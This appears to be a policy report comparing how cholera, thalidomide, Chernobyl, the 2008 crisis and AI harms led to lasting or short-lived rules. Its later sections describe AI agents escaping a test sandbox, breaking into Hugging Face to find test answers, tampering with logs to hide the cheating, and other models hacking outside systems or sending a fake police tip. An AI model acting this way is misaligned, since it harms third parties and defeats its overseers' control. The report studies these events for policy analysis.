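It is also weak evidence about the country as a whole. Paris held about 7 per cent of the French population just before the war, so even if sewers had given every Parisian three more years of life, they would have raised the national average by only about 0.2 years.

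## Other disasters that led to lasting or short-lived rules

The General Board of Health ended after ten years, while London's main sewers are still in use, but either outcome could be unusual. Cholera in two countries cannot show how often a disaster leads to lasting institutions. Researchers have compared many other disasters, mostly using theories by John Kingdon, Thomas Birkland and Robert Higgs. Each theory has implications for how long reforms last, though none was written to explain that.

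### Ready-made policies, attention and the ratchet

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain the political scientist Kingdon's 1984 theory that problems, policies and politics develop separately, and that a major change needs all three to come together in a brief "window of opportunity". Most windows close before anyone uses them. Kingdon argued that governments rarely notice a problem and then look for a solution. Attention moves on too quickly for anyone to design a policy from scratch, so the policy usually has to exist already. Its supporters may have spent years making it cheaper and more acceptable while waiting for a suitable problem.

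This fits the British law of 1848 well, since Chadwick's programme was ready before cholera returned. But it explains little about what happens to a law afterwards. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis note in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that the framework was designed to explain how issues get onto the agenda, and that researchers only later extended it to how policies are carried out and ended. A policy that has been through years of bargaining should have fewer opponents after it passes, but that is an inference from the theory.

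Birkland studied the events that open these windows. He defined a potential focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, harmful (or a sign of possible greater harm), concentrated on a particular place or group, and known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues write in *During Disaster* (2021) that many such events fail to change the agenda, and that a single event seldom opens a window. Policymakers learn more when similar events accumulate. Even a new law does not prove that they have learned anything, because it may only give more money to existing programmes.

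On this view, rules should last longer when they correct a failure that several disasters have exposed. Repeated cholera epidemics might therefore have mattered more than any single one, as Pichler-Baumgartner suggested for Linz. However, cholera does not fit the definition of a focusing event well. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 did not meet Birkland's definition, partly because experts had expected a pandemic and partly because this one unfolded slowly. Cholera was also expected, and the British government began preparing for it months before the first case in 1831.

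Higgs, an economic historian, makes the strongest prediction about durability. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the US government gained powers during the world wars and the Great Depression and never gave all of them back, which he called the "ratchet effect". Suppose a government's size is 100 before a crisis and would have grown to 110 over the next ten years anyway. The crisis pushes it up to 150, and it falls to 125 by the end of the decade. The ratchet effect is the 15 points above 110.

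Higgs gave two main reasons why the decline stops early. New agencies acquire staff and clients who defend them, and people who have lived under the new controls find them less alarming than they expected. Both take time, and a cholera epidemic was usually over in a town within months, while the wars and the Depression lasted for years. This may be why the British boards of 1831–32 disappeared so completely. Nearly every crisis leaves some trace, so the theory is hard to disprove unless its supporters specify in advance which powers should last. In this case, they could reply that the boards left a precedent.

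### What three disasters left behind

| Disaster | Office | Duty | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | More power for an existing US regulator | Companies must prove that new drugs are effective; still in force | None |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | An international association of nuclear operators, 1989 | Countries must report accidents that could affect others; still in force | Safety changes to reactors of the same type |
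| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Financial Stability Board, which still exists; a US consumer bureau, whose funding limit Congress nearly halved in 2025 | Stricter rules for banks; the US loosened some in 2018 | Systems for collecting and monitoring data |

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for nausea, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations, often of the arms and legs. It never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. But the company had already given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors, and the FDA later counted 17 affected children in the country.

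Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its high prices. By June 1962 a Senate committee had cut much of his bill. In July the *Washington Post* reported how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market, and in October a stronger bill became law.

Since 1938, companies had needed to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it if the agency did not object in time. The 1962 law required them to get the FDA's approval first and to provide "substantial evidence" from controlled studies that the drug worked. The requirement for evidence that a drug worked had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Kefauver's supporters had a policy ready and attached it to a different problem, much as Kingdon's theory predicts. The final law left out his measures on prices and patents.

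There is a stronger case that thalidomide caused Kefauver's drug law than that cholera caused the Public Health Act of 1848, because Kefauver's bill was in serious trouble a few weeks before the thalidomide news broke. Still, Congress was adding to an older system. It had passed the 1938 law after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. This fits Birkland's view that experience accumulates.

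The duty to prove effectiveness has lasted for more than sixty years, probably because the regulator did not have to look for violations. A company could not sell a new drug until it had satisfied the FDA, whereas a French landlord could ignore the housing law of 1850 unless the council appointed a commission. The FDA also applied the new standard to more than 3,000 products it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962, and judged nearly a third of them ineffective. Companies that had already paid for trials may have come to favor a rule that kept out cheaper rivals.

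### Chernobyl and the nuclear conventions

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive material spread across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties. One required countries to notify others of an accident that might affect them, and the other set out how countries would help each other in an emergency.

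They could act this fast because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to create a forum that both sides in the Cold War would accept.

The treaties have lasted, but they require fairly little, and neither sets safety standards for reactors. A separate 1994 convention on nuclear safety relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and has no penalties for unsafe plants. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which had the same severity rating as Chernobyl, the IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

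The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, led to no treaty, since very little radiation escaped and none of the harm crossed a border. But American power companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, and it became the model for the international operators' association founded after Chernobyl. So an institution that seems to be a response to one disaster may owe a lot to an earlier one.

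Three Mile Island also shows how easily people credit an accident with a change that was already happening. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) points out that American companies had cancelled many planned reactors before the accident, and that safety rules were already getting stricter. Csereklyei's *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2013) followed reactor construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that neither Three Mile Island nor the 1969 accident at Lucens, in Switzerland, had a negative effect on construction worldwide.

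### The financial crisis and the return of looser rules

The financial crisis of 2007–08 destroyed more than $2 trillion of asset value worldwide, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Chatham House, a policy institute in London. Governments replaced a weaker international forum with the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation. The Basel III agreement required banks to fund themselves with more of their owners' money so they could absorb larger losses. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened supervision and created a bureau to protect consumers.

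The Hoover Institution cites Dodd-Frank as an example of Higgs's ratchet effect. Most of the law survived, but Congress weakened an important part of it within eight years. In 2018 it raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply some rules to smaller banks. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that the looser rules and less assertive supervision had contributed. The older rules might not have saved the bank, because its main problem was rising interest rates and the official stress tests of the time focused on other dangers.

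Banks bore the cost of these rules every year, while the public had less and less reason to think about them. The same was true of drug companies after 1962, but a bank regulator's success is harder to see than a drug regulator's decision to keep a drug off the market.

Finance also has nothing quite as lasting as a sewer. Data systems help supervisors only while somebody keeps using them. Extra money from shareholders can protect a bank for years, but the bank can pay much of it out once the rule changes. By contrast, the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 led to a law that phased in double hulls for oil tankers. A ship built with two hulls would keep both even if Congress lost interest.

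### Which conditions seem to matter

Wilkinson and colleagues studied when a crisis could lead to international rules. They compared the financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, which differed in scale and in how governments responded. They concluded that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because all the major economies suffered, the cause was well understood, suitable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly.

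The WannaCry ransomware locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks. Hardly any international governance followed, because no international body was responsible for the problem or had a procedure ready. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts but led to few lasting international rules or institutions. Countries disagreed about its origin, competed for vaccines and distrusted experts. They adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, but Wilkinson and colleagues consider its most important provisions missing or non-binding.

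The size of the harm is clearly a poor guide to the response. It is much harder to tell which of the four conditions matter, because there are only three cases and the conditions mostly occurred together. Chernobyl, which Wilkinson and colleagues also count as a success, does not fit the condition that all major powers should suffer equally. The fallout hit the Soviet Union and its neighbours much harder than the United States, and everyone knew the reactor was Soviet. COVID-19, by contrast, harmed every major power but still divided them.

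The condition that institutions should already exist has better support, but it can be interpreted to fit different outcomes. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the failure over COVID-19 partly to the World Health Organization's lack of enforcement powers. The IAEA could not force countries to make their reactors safe in 1986 either, yet it succeeded, perhaps because the treaties required so little of governments.

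A clear cause and an available remedy seem at least as important. When scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, they had been studying the danger from certain industrial chemicals for more than ten years. The United Nations was already sponsoring negotiations, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. In 1987, governments agreed to restrict the chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in advance for the same reason. They cite a later amendment to the Protocol that was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016.

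These conditions concern agreements between countries. A national government can act even when harm doesn't cross borders, as Congress did in 1962 after a disaster that happened mostly abroad. But national reform still needs a political majority and a remedy that somebody is willing to pay for.

### The disasters after which little changed

People choose these cases because they are famous, and many are famous because a reform followed. AI Impacts lists twelve warning signs from technologies other than AI and describes at least some change in policy or practice after ten of them. That is not a reliable estimate of how often disasters lead to reform, because the list is a set of examples and forgotten disasters are unlikely to appear on it.

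*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) used a broader sample of 85 countries over eight years. Countries with more frequent or more severe natural disasters generally did not improve their policies for reducing disaster risk more than others did, after allowing for income, type of hazard and the quality of their initial policies. Birkland's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare list several disasters that triggered policy change, but Andrew in 1992 is the only hurricane they list as having had as much influence on state policy.

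The result from the 85 countries may not apply to industrial accidents, where a government can often identify a company and regulate it. Eight years is also a short period in which to look for reform. A similar study of Britain from 1848 to 1856 would have found few finished waterworks and missed the later compulsory laws. Still, the 85-country result is strong evidence against the idea that a bad enough disaster will reliably produce reform.

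Selecting successes can also make irrelevant conditions look important. Suppose that 100 disasters occur, and 20 lead to lasting reform. A capable institution existed beforehand in 70 of the 100, but made no difference:

| | Lasting reform | No lasting reform | Share with reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution existed | 14 | 56 | 20% |
| No institution | 6 | 24 | 20% |

Someone who studied only the 20 reforms would find an institution in 14 of them, or 70 per cent, and might well conclude that institutions are the key to success. They would have to include the 80 failures to see the mistake. Wilkinson and colleagues partly avoid this mistake by including COVID-19, but one failure is not enough to estimate how often each condition occurs without reform.

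Counting new laws would also miss some failures. *Policy Shock*, a 2017 book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes responses ranging from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to stricter standards and reorganised governments. A reform can even weaken protection against other hazards. Thomas A. Birkland found that the American focus on terrorism after September 2001 eroded the government's ability to manage natural disasters, which became obvious when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005 (Scholars Strategy Network, *Thomas A. Birkland*).

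### What an unbiased sample would need

A researcher would have to choose the disasters before looking at what followed them, for example by taking every industrial accident, epidemic or financial failure above a fixed level of harm in a fixed set of countries and years. The sample should also include near misses, although these are harder to find because many appear in public records only if somebody investigated them.

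The sample would also need similar places that had no disaster, since governments also pass safety laws in years without one. The German study of cholera and waterworks came close to this, because its 2,500 cities included those that escaped the epidemic of 1866. The Institute for New Economic Thinking describes another approach, which counts corporate scandals and new regulations separately over a long period. Media mentions of the two had a correlation of about 70 per cent over the whole period but only 25 per cent before 1946. The correlation alone does not show that scandals cause regulation, because newspapers may have started to write more about finance.

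Such a study would need many cases. Suppose that, within some period, 20 per cent of places that had a disaster create a lasting safety institution, compared with 10 per cent of places that did not. By the standard formula, a researcher would need about 200 places in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this doubling. Testing whether the effect depends on a clear cause or a ready remedy would take many more places.

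Researchers would then have to follow each reform for decades and record separately whether the office, the duty and the works survived. They should check budgets, staff and enforcement as well as whether the law has been repealed. Researchers who checked after five years would have counted both the General Board of Health and the original Dodd-Frank threshold as lasting.

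## What followed past harms from AI systems

Harms from AI systems are recent, and none has killed nearly as many people as a cholera epidemic. Some have still led to resignations, prosecutions and new laws, and a few of those responses are old enough to show whether they lasted. The most important recent case is a break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026. It prompted a lot of political activity, but by early December Congress had passed none of the bills that followed.

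### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused roughly 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning program to score claims for risk, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and officials checked the claims with the highest scores. Some families lost their homes, and more than a thousand children of the accused parents went into care.

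The program was only part of the cause. Officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, and the courts upheld that reading until 2019. Many parents would have suffered even if clerks had picked the files by hand, though the program probably directed more of the suspicion at immigrants.

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and led the next government too. The less dramatic responses lasted longer. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, and in 2023 it opened a unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. The government planned to raise the unit's budget from €1 million in 2023 to €3.6 million in 2026, still a tiny fraction of the billions of euros the state has had to set aside for compensation.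 A public register of government algorithms has also existed since December 2022, although agencies joined it voluntarily at first.

### Self-driving cars

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept reclassifying her and each time discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking, and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

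Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests within days, and Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020. The Safety Board, which can only make recommendations, asked the federal road safety regulator to require a safety assessment from every company that tested on public roads. The regulator kept these assessments voluntary. In 2021, three years after Herzberg's death, it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, though crashes of Teslas using driver assistance probably prompted the order at least as much as her death did. The regulator loosened the reporting rules in 2025, the same year its small automation office lost several specialists to federal job cuts.

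Regulators responded faster to a crash in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days after the crash.

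Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in state and federal penalties, a trivial sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into it. Losing the permits did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. The department could act quickly because California had required permits for years before the crash, so the case is better evidence that it helps to already have a regulator than that a harm can lead to one. The main addition since then is a law, in effect from July 2026, that lets police issue notices when driverless cars break traffic rules. Firefighters' complaints about blocked streets also contributed to the law.

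### Deaths linked to companion chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers fictional companions. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Character.AI agreed to settle with several families, including Setzer's, in January 2026, so no court decided whether its chatbot had caused his death.

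A California senator introduced SB 243 three months after the first lawsuit, and the governor signed it in October 2025. Since January 2026, companies that run companion chatbots have had to publish and follow a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images for that child.

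The link between harm and law is clearer here than in the Uber case, but the final law was weaker than the campaigners' proposals. Legislators dropped a ban on features that use unpredictable rewards to keep people chatting. On the day he signed SB 243, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

SB 243 may last fairly well because anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend on an agency's budget. But the publicity may have had more effect than the statute, since Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations in November 2025, before the law took effect.

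| Harm | Office | Duty | State of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits scandal | Algorithm unit, 2023 | None specific to algorithms at first | Planned budget of €3.6 million for 2026 |
| Uber, 2018 | None | Companies report crashes, from 2021 | Regulator loosened the rules in 2025 |
| Cruise, 2023 | None; the permit office already existed | Police notices for driverless cars | In force since July 2026 |
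| Chatbot deaths, 2024–25 | None | Suicide procedures and protections for children | In force since January 2026; first yearly reports due in July 2027 |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps without human direction) had broken into its systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

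OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had deliberately turned down some of their usual safeguards. It believed the test environment was isolated, but the models found a way onto the internet and then into Hugging Face, where they looked for the answers to the test. According to Chris Painter, president of the research organisation METR, OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, of which some 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

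The direct harm was small. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and nobody was hurt. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did not improve their scores, because most already had the answer the test required. The company still called the incident a "warning shot" because no human had directed the attack.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. In early July, the security team dealt with an outage the agents had caused, but did not realise how far the problem went, and testing resumed. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

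More disclosures followed. *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), a news site's summary of the magazine's investigation, reports that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May. OpenAI did not disclose either case until outside researchers had found it. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had hacked other organisations' systems during security exercises, and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked other companies. Anthropic later reported that models being tested had sent a fake tip to the police and submitted visa applications.

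The number of disclosures does not show how common such incidents are. Companies may have looked harder for them after July, and Senator Andy Kim pointed out that many incidents may never become public.

### Why the reporting laws missed it

California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but OpenAI probably had no duty to report the break-in under any of these laws. According to the magazine's investigation, the main thresholds are more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model also counts if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Under California's SB 53, developers must also report losing control of a model if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury.

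The break-in injured nobody. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. Even if that figure measured the damage, it would be a tenth of the threshold.

It is harder to say whether the rule on deception applies. Painter testified that the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, so the exception might not apply. But the episode would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer judges that first, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that the risk was not materially higher.

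Damage thresholds also make reporting depend on luck. If one in every 100 escapes of this kind did enough harm to meet the threshold, regulators would never hear about the other 99, and the first report might come only after a disaster. With a much lower threshold, officials could miss a serious incident among thousands of reports of minor faults. A narrower rule could avoid most of this problem, for example by requiring a short report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission.

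The laws also focus mainly on products that companies release. Peter Wallich, a former official at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that most regulation did not cover models that developers use internally. SB 53 is a partial exception because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. These summaries are company forecasts and may not include past incidents.

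In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required wider incident reporting, yearly audits and a way to shut models down. Legislators then passed SB 53, a narrower replacement, after heavy lobbying by the industry.

### Measures that were already under way

None of the three state laws was a response to Hugging Face. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. From 1 January 2027, the act requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

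The Illinois legislature almost certainly passed SB 315 before anyone outside the companies knew about the break-in, because it normally finishes its main session by the end of May. The governor signed the bill in July 2026, the month the break-in was disclosed, which makes the law easier to mistake for a response. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers.

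The federal government had also begun to change course. Kahn and Forlini trace this to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was very good at finding security flaws. In June President Trump invited developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but ruled out compulsory licensing. His administration then restricted exports of two Anthropic models for two weeks and asked OpenAI to delay the wider release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, thought the break-in might not lead to regulation by itself but would add to the alarm over Mythos. That seems right, so any law Congress passes now will have several causes.

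### Bills in Congress

The table lists the main federal bills that followed the disclosure.

| Bill | Date in 2026 | What it would do | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu–Moran | 23 July | Let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models | Not law |
| Gottheimer–Lawler, the Stop Rogue AI Act | 3 September | Have a federal agency write security standards for AI agents | Not law |
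| Hawley–Murphy | 1 October | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by agents | Not law |
| Trahan draft on liability | October | Make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care | Draft |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Current versions by December | Create a regulator that could block dangerous models | Not law; SAFE is a discussion draft |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the shutdown bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Two days is very little time to write a bill and find a sponsor from each party, so some of the work had probably been done earlier. If so, the incident created an opportunity to introduce an existing proposal, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts.

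The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would require much less of companies. Its standards would cover how organisations track the agents on their networks and record what the agents do (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). The agency would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to comply. Several security companies support the bill. A standard for organisations that use agents would have done little to stop this break-in, which began inside a developer's own test.

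In August a House member tried to fill that gap by adding rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. In the Senate, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune also held talks. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that those talks were prompted mainly by an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Less than a week later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance of passing anything before the November elections as essentially gone.

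The Senate hearing on 30 September showed why agreement was difficult. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired it, wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents cause. Most of the other Republicans echoed the president's warning that regulation could let China get ahead, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which censors the internet heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend.

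Congress's proposals have become stricter, though none has passed. In June, before the break-in, a bipartisan House framework would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). By 4 December there were three serious bills to regulate the most advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The bills are evidence that opinion moved, but sponsors risk far less by proposing a bill than the industry would lose if it became law, so opposition would probably become fiercer if one came close to passing.

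### The White House task force

The White House preferred agreements with the companies. On 29 September it announced an executive order and an accord in which AI executives promised "layers of controls and audits". Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that nobody can enforce it in court.

A few days later Trump named the leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force, including the director of national intelligence and the head of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force will build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems, but that members did not discuss new laws or rules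 at its first meeting.

The reporting system could be more useful than the state laws if it covers incidents well below their thresholds. The task force has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. No statute backs this arrangement, so it depends on the president's continued interest. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and Trump cancelled that order in January 2025, less than fifteen months later.

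### Lawsuits and the law on hacking

The administration also argued that the threat of lawsuits would keep companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they build, but it is far from clear that existing law does so.

The main federal law against hacking requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knowingly entered a computer without permission. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the law professor Paul Ohm, who said the reports on the incident would read like a confession if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But no employee asked the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring such a charge under the present law. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju replied that companies can no longer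 plead ignorance once their agents have done this several times. His argument gets stronger with each incident, although knowing that something could happen is different from intending it.

Civil law may reach further. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim would have to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by using too weak a test environment or too little monitoring. The Hawley–Murphy bill would similarly make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers liable however careful they had been, so victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a company that controls nearly all the evidence.

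Either rule helps only if somebody sues. Hugging Face had the strongest claim but chose not to sue, partly because it lacked the resources. It also works closely with OpenAI, which had brought it into a programme for trusted security users.

Other groups have gone to court instead. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. It did not ask for damages. OpenAI said the case had no merit, and it may be harder to win because the group was not the victim of the break-in. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies to stop them from developing the most advanced models at all, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).

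Alabama, California, and a coalition of Montana and 15 other states have also demanded information, each asking whether OpenAI broke consumer protection laws. These laws give officials the power to obtain documents, but legislators wrote them to catch companies that cheat customers, which makes them awkward for finding out why a company lost control of its software.

### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales. The EU passed the Act in 2024, so the timing of these powers was unrelated to Hugging Face.

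In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents. It was preparing to open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The Act exempts research, and both companies were still testing their models when the models got out. Lawyers therefore dispute whether the Commission can act at all, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, the EU could have a well-funded regulator with no authority over the stage of development in which these break-ins happened.

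### Changes inside the companies

The companies changed faster than any government. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It built more isolated test environments and now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. When the monitoring raises a severe alert, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

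These changes address the failures that OpenAI found, and they took time and money. The isolated environments are the nearest equivalent to sanitary works in any of these cases, but they are less permanent than a sewer because a company can reconfigure software in an afternoon, and would be under pressure to do so if a competitor were moving faster.

Outside reviewers had limited freedom at first. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study the break-in, and they published a 91-page analysis alongside OpenAI's 37-page technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and the days before its staff discovered the intrusion on 19 July. OpenAI also kept the final say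 over what they could publish.

The next arrangements gave evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

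Embedded evaluators could catch the kind of warning that OpenAI overlooked in May, because they would already be working inside the company when something went wrong. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, recommended that Congress make such evaluations compulsory. His organisation does this work for AI companies, so he had an interest in the proposal. For now, the companies choose their own evaluators and can end the agreements. Illinois is the only state with a law requiring yearly outside audits, which begin in 2028.

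### Too early to judge what will last

The four and a half months between OpenAI's disclosure and early December are too short a period to judge whether any of the responses will last. Congress has not passed a federal law in response so far, but one could still follow. The Dodd-Frank Act passed almost two years after the worst of the financial crisis.

Some of these responses face deadlines soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse unless a member reintroduces it. The task force's 120 days end in February. It will take longer to learn whether the reporting system has permanent staff and whether evaluators keep their access after publishing embarrassing findings. The audits in Illinois will not show before 2028 whether companies comply, and the models that broke into Hugging Face will probably be obsolete by then.

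## Where the cholera comparison holds and fails for AI

Responses to AI incidents are too recent to show what will last, so anyone who expects a disaster to produce lasting safety institutions has to argue partly from older cases such as cholera. That argument works only if AI shares the features that helped sanitary reform last. The table compares seven features, and its last column gives the support for each claim about AI, which is mostly weaker than the evidence about cholera.

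| Feature | Cholera | AI | Effect on the chance of lasting institutions | Basis for the AI side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | New to western Europe in 1831 | Also new | None by itself | Evidence |
| Repetition | Four British epidemics in 35 years | Frequent incidents, mostly small | Raises it, unless people get used to them | Analogy |
| Visibility | A public office counted deaths by district | Companies hold most of the evidence | Lowers it | Evidence from recent incidents |
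| Other benefits of the remedy | Clean water also reduced typhoid | Better security also stops human hackers; limits on training have few such benefits | Raises it for some measures only | Analogy |
| Upkeep | Sewers keep working with little political attention | Governments and companies can easily relax rules | Lowers it | Evidence from loosened rules |
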